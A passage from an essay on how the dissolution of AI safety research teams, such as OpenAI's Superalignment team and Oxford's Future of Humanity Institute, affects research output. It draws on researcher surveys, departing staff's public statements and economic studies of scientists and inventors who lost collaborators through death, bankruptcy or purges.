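Two organisations are too few to show how often agendas survive, and these two are unusual. Both were well known and had sympathetic readers, and their members had reasons to write everything down. A team of five whose employer moves them to product work will rarely publish a history, and may be unable to if its members have signed confidentiality agreements. The best-documented cases are likely to be those in which the most survived.

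The authors also have their own interests. A history written as an epitaph, like Sandberg's, naturally dwells more on what the institute started than on what it left unfinished. Sabien called agent foundations a "slam dunk" at the time, while talking with people MIRI was asking for money. Both men may be sincere and still give too favourable a picture. Outsiders could correct some of this bias by applying the test to lists of problems that the insiders did not select.

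The lack of a comparison group is harder to fix. Research groups often abandon problems without closing, as the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford did with enhancement ethics and MIRI did with its 2017 programme, so an agenda abandoned after a closure might have been abandoned anyway. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which opened in 2012, would be a reasonable comparison for the Oxford institute because the two shared a core subject and some of the same people. If a search found that 4 of 20 problems the Oxford institute had stated in 2019 were orphaned by 2026, compared with 3 of 20 at Cambridge, the closure would account for about one orphaned problem rather than four. With numbers that small, the difference could also be due to chance.

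## Surveys of researchers and the testimony of those who left

Some losses are known only to the members of a dissolved team, such as the projects they planned but never began, the results they never wrote up, and the weeks they spent looking for work or rebuilding their tools. Outsiders know how much time Abram Demski lost when his team left MIRI only because he wrote about it, and for most teams somebody would have to ask the former members.

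### Scientists' lost projects in the pandemic

The closest model for such a survey is *Loss of New Ideas* (2021), in which Jian Gao and colleagues asked scientists to compare their work in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, with their work in 2019. In January 2021 they emailed 240,000 addresses drawn at random from those of active authors in the United States and Europe. About 2 percent, or 4,672 people, began the survey, and the analysis used responses from 2,447 of them, all faculty members or leaders of research projects. An earlier round in April 2020 had provided 4,535 usable answers about working hours.

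In April 2020 the scientists were working 13.8 percent fewer hours than before the pandemic, but by January 2021 the gap had shrunk to 4.3 percent. These figures don't capture the decline in new projects. The share of scientists who began none rose from 8.9 percent in 2019 to 27.0 percent in 2020.

About a third of the respondents had worked on COVID-19, and their figures hardly changed. The others reported these changes:

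| Measure | Change from before the pandemic |
|---|---|
| Total working time | −5.1% |
| New publications | −9.0% |
| Papers submitted | −14.8% |
| New projects started | −36.2% |

The loss is smallest for finished papers and larger at each earlier stage, back to the first idea. A 36 percent fall in new projects is roughly one project per scientist a year. The paper's supplement gives a fall of about 57 percent for the same group, but 36 percent is more plausible because it fits better with the fall of about 27 percent across all respondents. If a third of respondents saw almost no change, a 36 percent fall among the rest gives about 24 percent overall, while a 57 percent fall gives about 38 percent.

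Gao and colleagues checked the answers against Dimensions, a database of publications. They took the papers linked to each respondent's email address, found the same papers in Dimensions and looked for an author with the respondent's name. This worked for 2,141 people, or about 87 percent. Reported publication counts correlated fairly well with those in the database, at 0.71 for 2019 and 0.75 for 2020. However, no database lists the projects that people start, so nobody could check the most important answer this way. Scientists in different fields may also define a project differently.

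The number of papers published can stay steady for some time after researchers begin starting fewer projects. Suppose a researcher starts three projects a year and each takes two years to become a paper. If the researcher's team dissolves and they then start only two a year, they will still publish three papers a year for the next two years. If they also finish an old draft in the first year, they will publish four that year. Gao and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in 2020, when scientists had time to write up existing research, submit drafts early and revive old projects.

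The pandemic disrupted almost everybody's work but left most teams in existence, so the 36 percent does not estimate what a dissolved team loses. The low response rate also makes the figure uncertain, since scientists who had a terrible year may have been too busy to answer or especially eager to report it. Women and people with young children reported the largest declines in new projects, so a small survey that missed them could badly underestimate the overall decline.

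One of the study's other measures would be misleading for a dissolved team. Gao and colleagues used about 9.5 million papers to calculate the share of co-author pairs who had never published together before. On papers unrelated to COVID-19, that share fell by about 5 percent in 2020, which fits the fall in new projects. But former members of a dissolved team have to find new colleagues, so their share of new pairs would probably rise because of disruption rather than fresh ideas.

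### Surveys of AI safety researchers

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They recruited most participants from a conference's attendee list and others through social media and searches for authors. The survey has no exact response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the open invitations. Respondents rated obstacles to doing studies with human participants from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of collaborators 1.7.

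One interviewee had a complete proposal for a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, at an estimated cost of $300,000, but lost a major grant and couldn't run it. Lost projects of this kind leave no record. Another interviewee put the cost of computational work at less than $1,000 per paper, and had a colleague who wanted to go back from large human studies to benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), which take only a few months. A researcher who loses an expensive study may therefore publish more papers the next year, because the replacement work is quicker. Two interviews can't show how common this is, and people who had already worked with human participants were probably more likely to agree to an interview.

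Other surveys have asked employers. *Survey results* (2025), from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, asked 38 people who run AI safety organisations whom they wanted to hire, which qualities were hardest to find and how applicants could improve their skills. MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The interviewees described a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. The interviewers chose the organisations themselves and call the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

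The MATS interviews suggest who is likely to find a new job. Employers wanted people who needed little supervision, and gave most weight to endorsements from trusted colleagues who had worked with the candidate. If that is typical, a senior member of a dissolved team should find another research post fairly quickly, but a junior one may not. The same 70 percent continuation rate could then mean losing mostly experienced researchers or mostly beginners. However, both surveys asked organisations that were still operating about the people they hoped to recruit.

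*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) comes closer to the right question. It describes a survey in which software engineers, product managers and others reported AI systems that they or their organisations had abandoned, as well as systems that they thought their organisations were wrong to continue. The survey covered AI development rather than safety research, but studies of abandoned research should also ask which projects continued by mistake. Asking only about what stopped will produce a list of regrets, which won't show whether the surviving projects deserved to continue.

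None of these surveys asked members of dissolved safety teams what was lost, and it appears that nobody has published one that did.

### What people said when they left OpenAI

Without a survey, the evidence consists of public statements, mostly about OpenAI. Jan Leike made one of the more specific statements when he resigned as co-head of the Superalignment team in May 2024. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, quotes him as saying that the team had been "struggling for compute", the computing power it needed for its research. Fortune later reported that the team never received the 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power that the company had pledged. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied publicly to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. He neither denied Leike's claim nor gave a figure, though OpenAI could easily have published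 one if it had kept the pledge.

Leike's complaint suggests that the dissolution itself caused a smaller loss. A team that lacks computing power produces less research than a well-equipped team of the same size, so less is lost when it ends. If OpenAI would have kept withholding the computing power, most of the damage came from the broken pledge and had begun months before the team ended.

Daniel Kokotajlo described to Goldman a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Some safety research would help attackers, as Delaney and colleagues point out, but communications and lobbying staff are not the obvious people to judge which research would. If Kokotajlo is right, security concerns don't fully explain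 the restrictions.

In Goldman's article, he named no paper that OpenAI had blocked or weakened, which makes the claim hard to test. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about AI risks was crucial, but did not address publishing.

Miles Brundage gave a more moderate account when he left in October 2024. He expected to have more impact outside the company, partly because he could publish freely, and said OpenAI had offered to support his new work. He thought it reasonable for companies to restrict publication to some extent, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but for him "the constraints have become too much". His role in writing the policy and his support for some restrictions make him a good witness to how strict it had become. However, he was describing his own case, and a policy researcher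 with opinions on regulation may well have faced more objections than someone studying sparse autoencoders.

If Brundage was right, OpenAI lost an adviser when he left, but his departure may have increased the amount of published work available to the field. Comparing his publications before and after October 2024 would partly test this.

OpenAI has said that the staff it reassigned from Mission Alignment do similar work in their new posts. Kokotajlo said something similar about Superalignment, and his statement is more persuasive because he was criticising the company at the time. But he said it only of some of the people who remained, and he had left before the team ended, so he probably heard it from friends still there. His statement also can't confirm what OpenAI said about a different team two years later. Nobody has said how much of their time the reassigned Mission Alignment staff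 spend on similar work.

### Grievance, loyalty and equity

Salib argues that people who give up a good job to warn of a danger should be believed. He reasons that OpenAI had the best models to study and immense resources, so a researcher worried about AI would leave only if safety work there had become hopeless. He considers but rejects the possibility that Superalignment was obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant, because Leike and Sutskever could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable.

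This is a good argument that they were sincere, at least in Leike's case. Salib describes only Leike's resignation as an explicit protest, so he has to guess Sutskever's motive. He also wrote within days of the resignations, before it was clear how little the two men would give up. Leike soon had a team at Anthropic, and Sutskever had his own company. Sincere people can still be wrong about how much research a team would have produced, especially their own team.

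Resentment can bias former employees' testimony, and so can interests they acquire after leaving. Some go to a competitor, and others start organisations whose funding depends on people continuing to worry about AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns about AI, looked at what had happened to six named whistleblowers. Three had founded organisations that try to hold AI companies to account, one still worked for the company where they had raised concerns, and one had won in court but couldn't find a job.

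People who stay have reasons to say that little was lost. Their employer pays them, controls their access to its models and may owe them shares that they receive only if they stay. Kokotajlo also warned of groupthink, saying that majority opinion and incentives shape what seems reasonable inside a company. Groupthink could also arise among former employees, who read one another's resignation letters and sometimes work together again.

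Until 2024, OpenAI's terms for departing staff distorted the evidence more directly. According to The Information, staff who left had to sign an agreement not to disparage the company to keep their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. For many, this was most of what OpenAI had paid them. The policy became public in May 2024, after Kokotajlo refused to sign, and OpenAI has since removed it. His refusal put his equity at risk, so it is stronger evidence of sincerity than a resignation followed by another well-paid job.

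The agreements blocked criticism but allowed praise, so outsiders can conclude very little from the silence or polite farewell message of someone who left before the policy ended. Testimony from those years probably understates how bad conditions were, even if the few people who did speak exaggerated. Confidential research stayed confidential after the policy ended, so former employees may now be able to say that the company has a good unpublished result, but not what it is.

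Equity can affect testimony even when no agreement restricts what a former employee says. A former employee who holds OpenAI shares could lose money if the company's reputation suffers, and the possible loss grows with the company's value. A survey could ask whether respondents still hold shares in their former employer and compare the answers of shareholders with those of other respondents.

### A questionnaire for former team members

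Six questions would cover most of what public records miss:

1. What share of your working time went to safety research in the team's last normal year, and what share does now?
2. How many research projects did you start in the twelve months before the team began to break up, and how many in the past twelve months? Count anything that took at least two weeks of your time.
3. Of the projects you were working on when the team ended, how many are finished, how many continue and how many have stopped? How many of those that stopped would you have dropped anyway?
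4. How many useful results, including failures, has the team left unpublished? Is the main obstacle time, lack of interest, the employer's decision or a confidentiality agreement?
5. How many weeks have you spent on job applications, raising money, and rebuilding code or data that you used to have?
6. What can you study or publish now that you could not before?

The second question defines a project because the pandemic survey did not. The third ends by asking what people would have done otherwise, although their guesses are not very reliable. The sixth lets people like Brundage and Demski report gains, which a questionnaire about losses would otherwise miss. Each question should also offer the answer "I am not free to say", recorded separately from zero. If half the team chose it for the fourth question, that would show how much of the record is unavailable.

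The survey should go to everyone who belonged to the team well before it ended, including those the employer reassigned and those who have left research. Members of similar teams that survived should answer the first two questions and the sixth, as a comparison group. Safety teams are small, so the survey would have to cover several. Even five teams of ten make only 50 people, and at the pandemic survey's response rate one of them would reply. Trusted former colleagues would therefore need to write to each person individually.

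Six months after the dissolution is a good time for the first round, because people soon forget how they spent their weeks. The organisers could ask the project question again after twelve months, when there are two full years to compare, and once more after two years. Asking a few hundred safety researchers the first two questions every year would be better still. Some of their teams will eventually dissolve, and regret about the dissolution will not have influenced their earlier answers.

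Even with a good response rate, a survey of former members can leave the size of the loss uncertain. Suppose six of ten former members reply, and together they started 12 projects in the year before the team dissolved and 6 in the year after, a fall of 50 percent. If the other four also started two projects each in the first year, the team's total was 20. The whole team's fall is then 70 percent if those four started nothing in the second year, and 30 percent if they carried on as before. Their papers and code could narrow the range, because a non-respondent who is still publishing safety research is probably still starting projects.

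Linking answers to public records in this way conflicts with anonymity. Gao and colleagues could match their respondents to Dimensions because they had written to known addresses. By contrast, AIWI's survey of staff at six leading AI companies, which is about raising concerns rather than lost research, lets respondents skip any question, including which company they work for. Coventry University's ethics board approved the design. AIWI checks that respondents work in the industry by asking about details only insiders would know. But it promises on its page to collect no metadata (information about how and when somebody answers) and elsewhere says that it monitors metadata on survey completion. Cautious employees who notice this contradiction may decide not to take part.

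Removing names would not make a team of seven anonymous, since a departure date and a research topic could identify almost anyone. A university group with no ties to the employers could hold the list of names, match the answers to publications and then destroy the record linking names to answers. It should publish only totals that combine several teams. People answer the fourth question with a number and an obstacle rather than a description, so they can usually respond without revealing a confidential result.

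Many people would still hesitate. According to *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, interviews with current and former insiders showed that many employees don't know, understand or trust their own company's system for reporting concerns, and they have little reason to trust a stranger's questionnaire more. The organisers face some risk too. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that involved approaching its employees. Anyone running this survey should get legal advice first and write to people at their private addresses.

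## Natural experiments on broken research teams in other fields

Safety teams are too few, and most are too small, for anyone to measure statistically what their members lose when they separate. Economists, however, have followed thousands of scientists and inventors who lost colleagues through a death, a bankruptcy or a political purge, and compared them with similar people who lost nobody. They call such an event a natural experiment if it separates people roughly at random, regardless of how well their research was going.

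### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Teams often dissolve because their work was already going badly. In those cases, output would have kept falling even if the employer had kept the team together, so comparing the years before and after the dissolution overstates the loss it caused.

Comparing output before and after a team dissolves can overstate the loss if output was already falling. Suppose a team publishes 14, 12 and 10 papers in its last three years, and its former members publish 8 and 6 in the next two. The yearly average falls from 12 to 7, but extending the earlier decline of two papers a year would also have predicted 8 and 6 if the team had stayed open.

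A comparison group, as recommended for head counts and publication counts, corrects for this. Economists call the method difference-in-differences:

effect of the dissolution = (members' average after − members' average before) − (comparison group's average after − comparison group's average before)

If a similar team that stayed open published 15, 13 and 11 papers in the first three years and then 9 and 7 in the next two, its average fell from 13 to 8 papers a year. The dissolved team's average fell from 12 to 7, so the effect of the dissolution is (7 − 12) − (8 − 13) = 0, meaning it did not reduce the team's output.

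The two teams' output must have been moving in parallel before the event, so economists check that it was. The amounts can differ. If the investigator had chosen a healthy team that published 12 papers every year, the formula would still have given a loss of five papers. Even when the earlier trends match perfectly, if a leader resigns in the same month that the employer dissolves the team, the method measures only the combined effect of the two events.

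### Losing a collaborator to death

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly. Sudden deaths rarely have anything to do with how the research was going. From about 10,000 elite scientists, they identified those who had died at 67 or younger while still active in research, and removed 136 whose colleagues could have seen the death coming. The remaining 112 had an average of 47 co-authors each on medical school faculties, which gave 5,267 pairs of deceased scientist and co-author.

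The comparison group consisted of scientists whose elite collaborators had not died. The researchers needed this group because a collaboration may grow more productive, peak and then fade even when both people are healthy. They matched the groups on career age, past output and the history of the collaboration.

After a star scientist died, collaborators' publications, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed lower. Close and recent collaborators lost slightly more than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance. The loss of the star's skills on joint projects therefore can't explain the whole decline. The decline also wasn't greater when the star had good connections to the main funding agency. It was greatest for collaborators who worked on the subjects closest to the star's, and for collaborators of the most heavily cited stars. Azoulay and colleagues concluded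 that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas they could not replace.

If that is right, the loss when a safety team dissolves can extend to people who were never on its roster. For example, a university researcher who regularly discussed problems with the team's leader may get less done after the leader moves to another research subject.

Stars are unusual, so the result may not apply to an ordinary colleague. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied inventors of all ranks by linking American patents to tax records. They found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor who had the same year of birth and number of patent applications, and assigned that person an imaginary death in the same year. They compared 14,150 co-inventors of the deceased inventors with 13,350 co-inventors of the matched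 inventors.

Eight years after an inventor died, the surviving co-inventors earned 4 percent less than they otherwise would have, about $7,000 a year. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15 percent lower. The gap opened gradually, partly because an invention usually takes more than a year to reach the patent office and work already under way still produced patents. A study that stopped after one year would have found very little loss. The loss appeared sooner in technologies where patents follow one another quickly.

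The loss seems to have come from the end of the collaboration itself. People who had worked for the same employer as the deceased but had never patented with them lost nothing. If anything, they patented slightly more, perhaps because they inherited resources or were promoted. Co-inventors of the deceased's co-inventors were also unaffected. The loss was about as large when one partner worked at a university and the other at a company, so disruption at a shared workplace can't explain it.

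The loss was greatest for pairs who had shared a large part of their work over a long time. Averaged over the years after a co-inventor's death, the survivors' patents fell by about 9 percent, but their patents without the deceased fell by only about 3 percent. Most of the loss was therefore joint inventions that never happened. The average pair had applied for only 1.7 patents together, the last of them six years before the death, so colleagues who work together every day probably lose more than these averages suggest.

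Jaravel and colleagues also asked whether good partners are hard to find or take a long time to develop. If finding them is the problem, people surrounded by similar inventors should recover better. Survivors in such places did find new co-inventors sooner, but they lost just as much as survivors elsewhere. The loss grew by about the same amount with each extra year since the pair's first joint patent, and four extra years added roughly as much as the average loss. This suggests that team-specific capital builds up mainly through experience, although the researchers caution that these comparisons between kinds of pairs don't prove causes.

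OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted 10 months and its Mission Alignment team 16 months, so neither had long to build up the capital that comes from working together, although some members had already collaborated before. The core staff of the Future of Humanity Institute had worked together for nearly two decades, and this evidence suggests that separating them would reduce research capacity far more per person.

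Junior researchers are likely to suffer most when a team dissolves. The survivors' earnings fell most when the deceased had been in a higher earnings bracket, with no clear loss when the deceased had been in a lower one. Employers in the MATS interviews were short of senior people, not junior ones, so a junior member of a dissolved safety team may also have the worst chance of finding a new research post.

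### Inventors after a bankruptcy

Bankruptcy is a closer parallel to a safety team dissolving than death is. Death removes one person and leaves everyone else in place, while bankruptcy often scatters colleagues who, like the members of a dissolved safety team, could in principle work together again. Baghai and colleagues studied about 12,000 inventors at 951 American firms that filed for bankruptcy between 1980 and 2015, using up to ten years of patents on either side of the filing. They included anyone who worked at the firm during the three years before the filing, so people who left early because they saw trouble coming still count.

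Baghai and colleagues first checked whether bankruptcy breaks up teams. They treated a team as intact if more than three-quarters of an inventor's co-authors from four years earlier still worked at the same firm. In the year of the filing and the year after, an inventor's chance of being in an intact team fell by about 20 percentage points, or a third. Two years after the filing, inventors had begun to form new teams that were as stable as the old ones.

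The inventors' output took longer to recover. Over the ten years after a bankruptcy, their patents fell by an average of 4 percent and citations per patent by 5 percent, with the largest declines in the first three to five years. To find out how much of this came from losing colleagues, the researchers measured the share of each inventor's earlier patents that had a co-author at the same firm. Inventors with no such co-authors showed no clear decline, while those who had one on every patent lost a further 6 percent in patents and 12 percent in citations per patent. This gap closed after five or six years, so a new team apparently needs several years to work as well as the old one.

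#### People who stopped inventing

These averages leave out some of the worst outcomes because they follow each inventor only until their last patent. Anyone who never patented again after the bankruptcy disappears from the data. Baghai and colleagues therefore separately measured the share of inventors still patenting, which was about 73 percent after one year, 67 percent after two and 50 percent after five. Those who had shared all their patents were 12 percentage points less likely to be active after two years than those who had shared none. After five years the gap was about 5 points, and the evidence for it was weak.

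This is the nearest equivalent to a continuation rate, but the decline from 73 to 50 percent doesn't measure the effect of bankruptcy. Inventors also retire or become managers at healthy firms, and the study gives no comparable rate for those firms. An inventor who continues working but keeps the results secret also counts as having stopped. The 12-point gap is more informative because both groups went through bankruptcy at the same firms.

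#### A percentage that is probably too low

The 6 percent figure needs careful interpretation because it comes from a logarithmic scale. Inventors often go a year without filing a patent, and zero has no logarithm, so Baghai and colleagues used the logarithm of one plus the number of patents. For people who patent rarely, changes on that scale are much smaller than the percentage changes in their output. An inventor who goes from one patent every two years to one every four has halved their output, but their average on the logarithmic scale falls by only 0.17, which a reader would naturally take for a 17 percent drop.

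As a check, the researchers also used a Poisson model, a standard method for counts that handles zeros directly. They describe its results as similar, but the effect has the same direction and a different size. The coefficient of −0.295 means that fully team-dependent inventors lost about 26 percent of their patents relative to those who had worked without colleagues, though the margin of error means the true loss could be from about 13 to 36 percent. The two methods weight prolific inventors differently, so neither is simply the right one. Anyone applying the result to another field should try both estimates, 6 and 26 percent.

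The choice also affects the comparison with deaths. Baghai and colleagues say that bankruptcies do less damage than the death of a co-inventor, and suggest that this is because the labour market keeps some teams together. That is plausible, but they are comparing their logarithmic figure with one from a count model. A bankruptcy can also separate someone from several colleagues at once, rather than just one.

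#### Whether bankruptcy caused the loss

Bankruptcies don't happen at random, but the evidence mostly suggests that poor inventors didn't cause these. Inventors at the bankrupt firms averaged 12 patents over their careers, compared with 7 for inventors who never went through a bankruptcy. The result also holds at firms that spent relatively little on research, whose inventors are unlikely to have caused the failure.

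Before the bankruptcy, inventors who always worked in teams had been at least as productive as the others, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that they were weaker inventors who relied on their colleagues. Their extra loss of patents also appears among the most prolific tenth of all inventors, although the extra loss of citations in that group could be due to chance.

The most useful safeguard is comparing team inventors with other inventors at the same firm in the same year. A shrinking budget, a bad product or a demoralised laboratory would affect both groups, so any difference between them needs another explanation. The two groups moved in parallel until the filing and diverged only afterwards. Controlling for each inventor's years at the firm hardly changed the result, so it doesn't seem to reflect longer-serving inventors' knowledge of one company's systems.

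Baghai and colleagues concede that they could not assign bankruptcies or teammates at random. Their tests do not rule out the possibility that team projects also need more equipment and money than solo projects. Team inventors would then lose more than lone inventors when the firm fails, even if their teammates were easy to replace. The same doubt would apply to a safety team that lost its computing power along with its members.

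#### What protected teams

The extra loss depended heavily on what happened to the firm, and on whether courts in its state enforced non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a competitor. The table shows the loss for inventors who had shared all their patents, relative to colleagues who had shared none. The figures use the logarithmic scale, so they are more useful for comparing rows than for reading as exact percentages.

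| Circumstances | Patents | Citations per patent |
|---|---|---|
| Firm liquidated | −9% | −21% |
| Firm not liquidated | −4% | −10% |
| Firm bought by an industrial company | No loss | No loss |
| Strong enforcement of non-compete clauses | −7% | −18% |
| Weak or no enforcement | −3% (could be chance) | −5% (could be chance) |

The benefit of an industrial buyer is well established, but purchase by a financial investor did not help in the same way. The difference between liquidated and other firms is only marginally significant. For a safety team, the closest equivalent to an industrial purchase would be another organisation taking over the whole group and its work, which is much more than offering jobs to its members.

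The evidence that moving together protects output is less direct. Baghai and colleagues listed every possible pair of still-active inventors at each firm, about 4.4 million pairs, most of whom had never worked together. Only 0.7 percent moved to the same new employer. Pairs who had collaborated were more likely to do so, especially if other inventors often cited their joint patents. Even so, the estimates imply that a pair who had written all their patents together had only about a 4.5 percent chance of moving together. Many of the other pairs may have stayed together at the reorganised firm, which the researchers didn't count as a joint move.

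The study's conclusion that joint moves limit the loss rests largely on its non-compete results. Where the law made it harder to follow a colleague, fewer pairs moved together and team inventors lost more. The study does not directly compare the later output of people who moved together with that of people who moved alone.

### Lost scientists and lost buildings

An employer that dissolves a team usually keeps its computers, code and offices. Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) offers evidence on how useful these are without the people. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from universities in Germany, and later in Austria. During the war, Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings. Some science departments lost more than half their researchers while others lost none, and the damage to buildings varied just as widely.

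Waldinger compared the departments' publications over the following decades. Losing a tenth of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments normally differ), while losing a tenth of its buildings reduced it by about 0.05. The bombed departments had recovered by the 1960s, but the dismissals still affected output in 1980. Waldinger found that departments that lost their best scientists went on to hire less able ones, which helps explain why the damage lasted so long.

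The decades of damage that Waldinger found are consistent with the recovery that Baghai and colleagues found after five or six years, because Waldinger followed departments and so measured the employer's loss. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their careers in Britain or the United States, and their later work counts towards the field's output. A company that dissolves its safety team may likewise struggle to attract good safety researchers for years, even if its former staff are doing well at a competitor.

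Waldinger separately studied the scientists who stayed after the dismissals. Jaravel and colleagues report his finding that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a researcher's publications by 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. He found no effect from losing other colleagues at the same university. This agrees with the evidence from inventors' deaths, where co-workers who had not collaborated with the deceased showed no loss.

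The comparison between people and buildings may understate how much equipment matters to a safety team. A physicist in the 1930s could often keep working with modest equipment, and public money could rebuild a destroyed laboratory. A safety researcher who has lost access to a company's unreleased models can't rebuild them, even at a good new employer.

### When outsiders take over a subject

The studies so far concern people close to the loss. Even if those people don't recover, their subject can if others take it up. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists between 1975 and 2003. Some had been ill for a long time, but the main results also hold for sudden deaths.

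The researchers needed to define each scientist's subject without relying on who knew whom. They took the papers each scientist had published as senior author in the last five years of life, and used an algorithm to find other papers with similar titles, abstracts and subject keywords. Each original paper and the papers similar to it formed one narrow subfield. The researchers then compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a star scientist with 31,142 whose stars were still alive.

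After a star's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6 percent. The total rose by about 5 percent, though the true change could be zero. The total could rise despite the steep fall among collaborators because they had written only about 11 percent of the papers before the death. Five years after the death, the extra papers by other scientists fully made up for the missing ones.

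The number of papers by non-collaborators that would rank among the most cited 1 percent of their year rose by about 38 percent, while the number of their rarely cited papers hardly changed. Most of the newcomers came from other fields. They worked on central questions in the subfield, but they were less likely to build on the star's papers and drew on ideas from elsewhere. Non-collaborators also received more grants, while former collaborators received fewer.

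The 5 percent rise in papers on a subject after a star researcher's death is the strongest evidence that losing a leading researcher can benefit a subject. It implies that an estimate based only on former team members may overstate the field's loss, perhaps badly. But the rise isn't the net effect on the subject, because the total excludes the star's own papers, both before and after the death. The work the star would have done is an additional loss.

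Outsiders are likely to make up for a dissolved team only under certain conditions. In the life sciences, they seem to have stayed out of a star scientist's subfield because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars used their control of funding or journals to block them. After a star died, fewer outsiders entered if the star's former collaborators could still limit access to funding or journals, or if the subfield was tightly knit around a few techniques.

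It is harder to tell whom a safety team deters. A university group may well avoid a subject if OpenAI is working on it with far more computing power, and might enter once OpenAI's team has gone. But many safety subjects have few researchers because there is little money or interest, and dissolving a team changes neither, so nobody is waiting to enter those subjects.

Enough people must also be able to do the work. In the average subfield, people who had never collaborated with the star wrote about 89 percent of the papers, so a large community already existed. By contrast, MIRI accounted for more than half of the researchers that McAleese counted in agent foundations. A subject that depends this much on one organisation has few other people to continue it, and outsiders would need time to learn it. Outsiders face a further barrier when the research requires a company's unreleased models,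 because the company decides who gets access.

Finally, entry may come too late. Five years is not long in the life sciences, where a subfield can last for decades, but a method for controlling AI systems is most useful before companies build those systems. Someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years should therefore count much of a five-year delay as a permanent loss. The delay matters much less if such AI is expected in 2050.

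Newcomers may also advance a subject without continuing the dissolved team's approach. For example, researchers from another field might use new methods to detect deception in AI models, while nobody pursues the team's own agenda. This is a loss only if the old approach was better than the new one or would have complemented it.

### How well the results apply to AI safety

These studies count patents on any subject, so an inventor who switches from medical devices to door locks still counts as fully productive as long as they keep patenting. But a safety researcher who moves to product work is lost to safety research, however productive they are. The bankruptcy results can therefore help estimate how much separation reduces the productivity of people who stay in safety, but not how many stay. They are least useful for reassignments like those at OpenAI, where the main question is what people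 now work on.

The teams also break up for different reasons. A bankrupt firm has run out of money, but other firms may still want its inventors' skills. An employer that dissolves a safety team may have decided that it doesn't want the research. If competitors decide the same at about the same time, former members will have far fewer places to go than the inventors had.

While competitors are still hiring, the small number of employers could reduce the loss, because former colleagues are more likely to work together again when only a handful of organisations do similar work. All four people from the Fortune list who clearly remained in safety research went to Anthropic, a reunion rate that would be unusually high among the inventors. Many AI companies are also in California, where courts do not enforce non-compete clauses. Based on the bankruptcy evidence, this should make the loss smaller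 than average. Teams in places such as London, where employers can enforce reasonable clauses, have less protection.

Rapid growth in a field makes new colleagues easier to find, but this helps less than it seems, because the inventors who found new partners quickly lost as much as those who did not. They lacked shared experience with their new partners, which takes just as long to build in a growing field. It may take even longer if the newcomers need a lot of training.

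AI researchers can finish a project in months, while many patents take years. Two AI researchers may complete as many projects together in one year as a pair of inventors does in four. If team-specific capital comes from working on projects together rather than from time spent together, both the loss and the recovery should come sooner in AI safety. It would then be a mistake to assume that a former team member's output stays low for five or six years.

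Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as pure mathematics, where teams are tiny, or particle physics, where they are huge. AI safety includes something like both extremes. Agent foundations resembles mathematics, so losing one or two collaborators could matter much more than losing equipment, which could hardly matter at all. Experiments on the largest models are closer to particle physics because they depend on an organisation that few outsiders could replace.

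All of these studies also describe research that people did themselves. At Anthropic, Wen and colleagues used agents that ran hundreds of hours of experiments for a few human researchers. If agents take over most of the routine work, teams may depend less on knowing how to divide tasks among colleagues and more on knowing whose judgement to trust. Nobody has measured either change, so the older percentages should have a wider margin of error.

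#### Interrupted and cancelled grants

Funding gaps are a closer analogy for an independent safety group losing its main donor. Wei Yang Tham and colleagues' *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) examines laboratories that relied on a single large grant from the US National Institutes of Health. When renewal came more than 30 days late, the probability that a staff member was no longer employed in the United States rose by about 3 percentage points, a 40 percent increase. Many of these laboratories eventually got their money, so a permanent closure would probably drive away more people.

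The American government's cancellation of thousands of research grants in 2025 could eventually provide a better comparison. Some universities lost most of their federal grants at once, so the cuts there did not depend on how well each laboratory was performing. Researchers could compare staff at the affected laboratories with people in similar laboratories elsewhere, and follow those who left research as well as those who found new posts. They would have to account for grants that courts later restored, and for people who had begun looking for other work before their funding ended.

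Results available in 2026 can cover only the first year or so. They may already show who has lost a job or left the country, but the effect on papers will take longer to appear because of publication lag.

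## Mentorship: the researchers a team would have trained

Dissolving a team can also keep new people from entering the field. Suppose a senior researcher supervises three beginners a year, and after the team dissolves takes a research post with no juniors. This person counts as fully retained in the continuation rate. But a physics student who would have trained with them in 2027, and might have been leading a project by 2030, goes to work for a bank instead. Nobody will notice this loss, because the student never appeared on a staff page, in a paper or in a survey.

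People who still enter the field may also get worse training than the old team would have given them. This is easier to study than the loss of people who never enter, because those who enter leave records.

### Doctoral students after the dismissals of 1933

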